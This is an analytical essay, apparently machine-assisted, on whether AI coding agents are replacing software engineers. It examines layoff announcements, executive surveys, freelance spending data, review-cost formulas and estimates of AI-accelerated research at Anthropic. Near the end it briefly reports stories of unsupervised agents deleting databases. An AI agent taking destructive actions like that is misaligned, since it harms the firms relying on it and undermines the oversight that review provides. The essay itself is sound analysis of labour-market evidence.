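
Intuit's denial deserves the same caution as the other companies' claims. Intuit said it was removing management layers and "coordination-heavy roles", which sounds much like Block's flatter teams, yet Block's chief executive credited AI for this kind of change and Intuit's said AI had nothing to do with it. Both may have been sincere, but they also had audiences to consider. Investors may reward a company for cutting jobs through AI, while customers and remaining staff may resent it.

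The essay argues that AI will not cause mass layoffs of engineers. It reports that every story of such layoffs its two authors examined had similar weaknesses, and it describes three of the stories. These examples are enough to show that headlines about AI layoffs are unreliable, but not that AI had no part in any of the cuts.

### Blaming AI for other cuts

When a company attributes job cuts to AI but made them for other reasons, critics call it "AI washing". In a survey by Resume Templates, a site for job seekers, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial trouble. Outsiders therefore need other evidence before accepting such an explanation. The survey doesn't show that 59% of these explanations are false, though, because managers can emphasise AI's role without inventing it.

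J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, asks companies preparing AI layoffs whether they have a tested AI system ready to do the work. He says that nine times out of ten they don't and haven't started on one. Forrester sells advice to such companies, and its clients may not be typical, but his question is worth asking about any AI layoff announcement.

Companies cite AI as a cause of layoffs much less often in official filings than in their announcements. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so. Its notice covered 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or 0.2%.

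The true share is probably higher. Employers decide for themselves whether AI was a cause, and a lawyer may advise against ticking the box when several causes are arguable. The notices also leave out the people a firm never hired. Even so, the filings suggest that tested AI systems were not yet replacing large numbers of workers in New York.

### What executives say about their own firms

Many firms appear to have cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* quotes a January 2026 *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives worldwide, in which 21% said they had made large headcount reductions in anticipation of AI and another 39% said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% said they had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use.

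The survey answers cover all staff, so the share for engineers could be quite different. They still help explain how people could lose jobs to AI before it does any of their work. When an engineer loses her job because her employer expects too much of AI agents, no tool has replaced her, and her former colleagues have to do her work or it doesn't get done. The survey also fits Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment began to fall at many firms before they had advertised any AI jobs.

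Executives have also predicted more workforce cuts from AI than companies later reported. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two of McKinsey's annual surveys. In the earlier one, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. These figures also cover all occupations, and the respondents may have differed between years.

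The most recent survey on engineers comes from Karat, which evaluates engineering candidates for employers. Karat's *AI Is Making Top Engineers More Valuable* (2026) reports that 90% of US technology leaders are using AI to increase output without reducing engineering headcount. Worldwide, 75% of technology leaders said that a strong engineer is worth at least three times what the firm pays them.

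Karat benefits when firms hire engineers and worry about choosing good ones, and both results encourage both. It has also tied its research to its products before. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, Karat published an earlier survey of 400 engineering leaders in the US, India and China on the day it launched an AI-enabled evaluation service.

Karat's *The human AI workforce transformation is here* describes the 90% as "maintaining or growing" their engineering headcount, which combines firms that grew with firms that stayed the same size. The figure therefore doesn't show whether total engineering employment rose or fell. Suppose there are 100 firms with equal numbers of engineers, and ten of them cut 30% of their engineers. If the other 90 stay the same size, total employment falls by 3%. If 45 of those 90 grow by 10% and the rest stay the same, it rises by 1.5%.

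A year earlier, IT Brew's *AI is changing the workforce—kind of* (2025) cited a Karat finding that 85% of technology leaders expected to continue hiring software developers. A firm that cut its hiring from 50 developers a year to five would still be hiring. Together, the answers make it unlikely that most US firms have been cutting engineers outright, but they are compatible with a large fall in recruitment, which Raymond and Dillon found among firms that bought Copilot.

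### What would show that agents replaced engineers

A company's statement is good evidence of what its managers want people to believe and fair evidence of what they plan to do. It is weak evidence of AI's effect on engineering jobs, because even an honest chief executive doesn't know how many engineers the firm would have employed without AI. Chen and Stratton compared hundreds of firms and could estimate this only for the average one.

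To show that AI replaced engineers, a company would have to identify the posts it removed and the work those engineers did. It would then have to show that agents, rather than colleagues, a contractor or an office abroad, now do that work to a similar standard, and wait long enough to see whether it rehired. A record of releases and failures over the following year would be more convincing than the share of code that AI writes. None of the accounts of Salesforce, Block, Snap or Intuit includes such a record.

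Rehiring would be a sign that a company had cut too many jobs. The best-known reversal is at Klarna, a payments company that shifted back towards human staff in 2025, but that was in customer service, not engineering. Companies have also retreated from AI projects without necessarily rehiring anyone. Tim Herbert of CompTIA, the technology trade association, told IT Brew that a fairly high number had backtracked, for reasons ranging from how well the tools performed to how firms had introduced them.

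A firm that has cut engineers also depends more on its AI supplier. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when the journalist Gergely met Sumner, US export controls had made the model that rewrote Bun unavailable. Bun still had engineers who could maintain the new code, which Sumner had kept close to the old version so that they would understand it.

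## Where the tools replace work, and whether stronger agents will extend this

An AI coding tool's effect on jobs depends partly on what the firm would have done without it. The online retailer's engineers would have fixed the delivery dates by hand. An agent lets them do it faster, because they know how the site should behave and can tell whether a repair is sound. A physiotherapy clinic that wants an online booking form has no software engineers. It can hire a freelancer, subscribe to booking software, or have its manager build the form with an agent. If the manager builds it and the clinic would otherwise have hired the freelancer, the agent has replaced a paid job, although the clinic's own headcount hasn't changed.

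Suppose the freelancer would charge $4,000 and the manager's time costs $60 an hour. If she needs 30 hours to describe the form, test it and have the agent correct it, her time costs $1,800, less than half the freelancer's price. A subscription at $80 a month is harder to undercut, because its supplier can spread its engineers' pay over thousands of clinics. If the agent costs $20 a month and the manager spends an hour a month on repairs, her form also costs $80 a month to run, and the clinic never recovers the $1,800. Agents are therefore more likely to replace custom work for a single client than software that many clients share.

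The manager also can't judge the code. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish "vibe coding", in which the user tells an agent what to do and never reviews the code, from "agentic engineering", in which a skilled person supervises the agent and is responsible for the result. They cite SWE-chat, a collection of open-source developers' sessions with agents. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' commits, and vibe-coded commits introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of commits written by people alone. The developers volunteered their sessions, so the figures are rough. But a vulnerability in the booking form could expose patients' details, and nobody at the clinic would know it was there.

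### What firms stopped buying from freelancers

The best spending data come from Ramp, which handles other firms' card payments and bills. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), who works for Ramp, used its records to compare what firms paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr with what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic. The data run from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, and all the firms had paid freelancers through these marketplaces in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

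The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the AI suppliers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. In the first quarter of 2026, the shares were 0.10% and 5.98%, according to Stevens's figures in *What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026). By then, 58.5% of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped using them.

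Some of these firms would have stopped using freelancers anyway. Stevens selected firms that were all using them in early 2022, so the proportion could only fall. By late 2025, the marketplaces' share of every $1,000 spent had fallen by $5.20, while the AI suppliers' share had risen by $28.50, so most of the AI spending must have had a purpose other than replacing freelancers.

Stevens therefore compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them little. If AI was replacing freelancers, the heavy users should have cut more freelance spending and added more AI spending. In simplified form, his model is

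$$s_{i,t}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\delta_t E_i.$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the share of firm $i$'s spending that goes to freelancers in quarter $t$, $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between firms, and $\gamma_t$ accounts for anything that affected all firms in that quarter. $E_i$ is how heavily the firm relied on freelancers before ChatGPT, and $\delta_t$ measures how much more the freelance share changed at firms that had relied more on freelancers. Stevens estimated the model again for AI spending, then divided these firms' additional AI spending by their additional cut in freelance spending.

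He found that the firms that had relied on freelancers most spent an additional $0.03 on AI for each $1 they cut from freelance work. The next most reliant group spent an additional $0.30.

The true cost is probably higher. The model leaves out any increase in AI spending that was the same for heavy and light users, even if some of it paid for work that freelancers used to do. Stevens also could not see what firms spent on running AI systems in-house or on additional engineers to build and maintain them. If a firm dropped a freelancer and hired an engineer, the records would show the lost contract but not the new salary.

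Part of the cut may have been unrelated to AI. A firm with one big freelance project in spring 2022 would count as a heavy user and would have cut back once the project ended. Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users' spending was already higher in late 2021 than in the two quarters he used as a baseline, which suggests it was falling before ChatGPT. His data also combine software with writing, design and other freelance work, and leave out AI tools from Microsoft and Google. They make it likely that firms are replacing some freelance work with AI, but they don't show how much of that work was coding.

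Ramp's *AI's first substitution* gives two reasons why freelancers are easier to replace than staff. Clients can let a freelancer's contract lapse without owing severance, and they tend to hire freelancers for well-defined tasks that need little knowledge of the firm. The retailer's engineer who knows why gift orders work differently is harder to replace, both as an employee and because the work requires knowledge of the firm.

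*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research on freelance work in which demand fell most for short jobs in fields where AI is a good substitute, such as writing and translation. In fields where AI complements workers, such as machine-learning programming, experienced freelancers got more work and novices got less, much as junior engineers have lost out in firms' hiring.

However, counts of freelance adverts can mislead as a measure of how much work clients buy. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), which draws on ChatGPT use and Upwork job postings, reports that clients are changing how they combine tasks into projects. A client who posts one large job instead of three small ones cuts the number of adverts by two-thirds without buying any less work.

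### Jobs a large firm can hand over entirely

Large firms have some work that resembles a freelance contract, in that someone can write down in advance what counts as finished and a computer can check the result. Examples include speeding up a slow script, and rewrites and migrations where tests for the old system already exist.

Automatic checking matters so much because of what it does to the cost of each change:

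$$\text{cost per accepted change}=\frac{a+c}{p}+qD$$

An attempt by the agent costs $a$ to make and $c$ to check, and passes the check with probability $p$. An attempt that passes still has a probability $q$ of containing a serious fault, which would cost the firm $D$.

Take a repair that would occupy an engineer for five hours, or $500 at $100 an hour. Each attempt by the agent costs $10. Leaving serious faults aside for the moment, the repair costs:

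| How the firm checks each attempt | Half of attempts pass | 90% of attempts pass |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests, at almost no cost | $20 | $11 |
| An engineer, for two hours | $420 | $233 |

When half the attempts pass and an engineer reads each one, the agent saves only $80. If automatic tests check the attempts instead, the same agent saves $480, which is more than a much better agent would save if an engineer still had to check its work. The formula assumes that every new attempt is equally likely to pass, which is optimistic when the agent has misunderstood the repair.

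The last term in the formula limits what a firm can hand over. If 1% of accepted changes contain a fault that costs $50,000, such as charging customers twice, these faults add an average of $500 to the cost of each change, which cancels the saving. The retailer might therefore drop human review for its help pages but keep it for payments, even if the agent is equally good at both.

Jobs made up mostly of well-defined coding were already declining before agents arrived. US statistics have long counted programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code, separately from software engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programmer jobs have been shrinking in number and pay much less than software engineering jobs.

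### Why deciding and delivering might stay with people

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. They argue that AI has already compressed the second layer, but that the other two are hard to automate for reasons that better models alone won't remove.

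A team deciding what to build has to weigh users' needs, the market, the firm's priorities and sometimes regulation. Agents can take over some of these decisions. But once every firm's agents can make a decision well, making it well no longer gives any firm an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions. Software also keeps getting more complex, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no end to this process.

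Delivery needs people partly because agents are still so unreliable that releasing important code nobody has read could ruin a firm. If agents become reliable, society can still choose to hold people accountable through professional norms and law. Engineers would then control agents much as a crane operator controls the machine that does the lifting. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Narayanan was presenting the model as a hamburger, in which execution, the middle layer, had shrunk and the work before and after it had grown.

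They argue that even instant, perfect execution would change little, because execution is already a small part of the work. This is their response to the view that mass layoffs are still to come.

This is a good explanation of why a firm can't dismiss all its engineers, but it is less useful for working out how many the firm needs. The retailer could keep only ten of its 100 engineers to make decisions and take responsibility, and people would still control both layers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software to grow enough to prevent such cuts, but past growth is only weak evidence of how demand responds to cost.

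The accountability argument is also weaker for ordinary software than for products such as medical devices. The essay itself describes software as a sector with very few regulatory barriers. The retailer has engineers read changes mainly because mistakes are expensive, and that reason weakens as agents make fewer mistakes.

### The argument that agents will take over the rest

Opponents of this view expect agents to learn review, design and planning as they learned coding. Their best evidence comes from AI research, where agents are most advanced. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data, including headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and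 October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up the researchers themselves far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come from more training compute (computing power) as well as from better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula that gives them equal weight:

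$$\text{progress in methods}\propto\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

If compute keeps growing as before, progress two to three times as fast requires labour that is four to nine times as effective. Researchers would also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour would need to be about ten times as effective, with wide uncertainty.

Faster coding alone could not produce a tenfold gain. If coding takes a share $w$ of someone's time and a tool makes it instant, that person can finish at most $1/(1-w)$ times as much work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite studies that put the share at 9% to 61% for software developers, so the maximum is between 1.1 and 2.6 times as much. If the tenfold estimate is right and researchers divide their time in a similar way, AI must already save them most of the time they spend planning experiments and judging results.

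Cotra expects the speed-up to compound as better models help to build their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. He also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Agents would then decide what to work on, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep doing. An engineer's job would be safe only while the value she added to what the agents could deliver alone exceeded her salary.

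The tenfold figure depends heavily on how experiment compute changed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, and that the extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under 50%. He uses a formula close to Cotra's, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to be 5.3 times as effective if compute grows as before. If compute rises by the same factor as labour, labour has to be only 2.5 times as effective, which faster coding alone could achieve.

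The doubling is uncertain. It rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, and the estimate from that index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the point Mowshowitz relies on.

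In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's figure. But engineers have overestimated such gains before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### What the late-2026 evidence supports

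Bot Mutiny reports that agents at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on their own, though researchers saw early signs that this might come soon. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. This is augmentation, because a person still chooses the ideas. Anthropic similarly describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's code.

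Anthropic also kept hiring. According to Brinsa, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Cotra's calculation assumes that the human workforce is growing at about its old rate. A company's staff can therefore grow even when each person becomes much more productive. However, Anthropic is competing with other developers and gains a great deal from each improvement. A retailer with the same agents might have much less reason to hire.

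Agents can complete increasingly long tasks, which favours the opposing view. Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they complete about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person that long. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a working month, about 160 hours, in the summer of 2027 and a working year in the autumn of 2028.

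METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take someone new to the project, so they are a better guide to the future of outsourced work than of in-house jobs. An agent that succeeds half the time on well-specified tasks that take a person 27 hours competes directly with a freelancer, provided the client can tell which attempts succeeded. The retailer's engineers can often tell, but the clinic's manager can't, so a firm with its own engineers may find it easier to stop using freelancers than a firm without any.

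FrontierCode 2.0 comes closer to testing delivery. This benchmark, released in October 2026 by Cognition, which sells a coding agent, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainers would merge them. The best model in Anthropic's November comparison, its own Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%. If the score is read as a pass rate, about half of the agent's changes would be unsuitable to merge, and a person or very good tests would still have to identify them.

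That result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of agents in 2026, but it can't show that the barrier is permanent. If scores on such benchmarks reach 95%, a more informative test will be whether firms still have engineers read nearly every change. If they do, something other than capability is keeping people in the work; otherwise, review was just a task that agents took longer to learn. In the GitHub model of software production, agents that need no review also remove the limit that human checking places on each stage.

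### Signs that agents are replacing engineers

A firm could show that agents had taken over review by merging many changes that no person had read, without an increase in failures. It would have to count system failures and security faults over a year or more, because some faults stay hidden for months. The unread changes would also have to include important ones. If the retailer exempts only its help pages from review, a low failure rate there would not show that changes to its payment system can safely go unread.

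The most convincing method would be to randomly choose which changes of each kind skip human review. Suppose 2% of the retailer's reviewed changes cause a failure. If review makes no difference, 1,000 unreviewed changes should cause about 20 failures, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 11 and 29. Forty failures would be clear evidence that review still mattered. A trial with 100 changes would be too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

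Narayanan and Kapoor regard stories of unsupervised agents deleting databases as rare exceptions, but they call the lack of data on poorly supervised use in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps.

The sign that agents are replacing jobs is a firm finishing more software with fewer engineers. The count of engineers has to include contractors and staff abroad, and output has to be measured in finished features or releases because agents inflate lines of code. The same pattern could appear while engineers still review everything. Tools that only make engineers faster will produce it if the firm's demand elasticity is between 0 and 1, meaning that the firm wants more software, but not as much more as its existing engineers could now produce. Falling staff numbers are evidence that agents are doing whole jobs only if unreviewed work is also growing and failures are not.

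The business-software company that He and colleagues studied comes closest to meeting the test for review, since the share of its changes that people read fell and the share that the team had to reverse did not rise. But the company had more people reviewing code than before, and Anthropic was still hiring as its research sped up, so neither company has shown that it can finish more software with fewer engineers.
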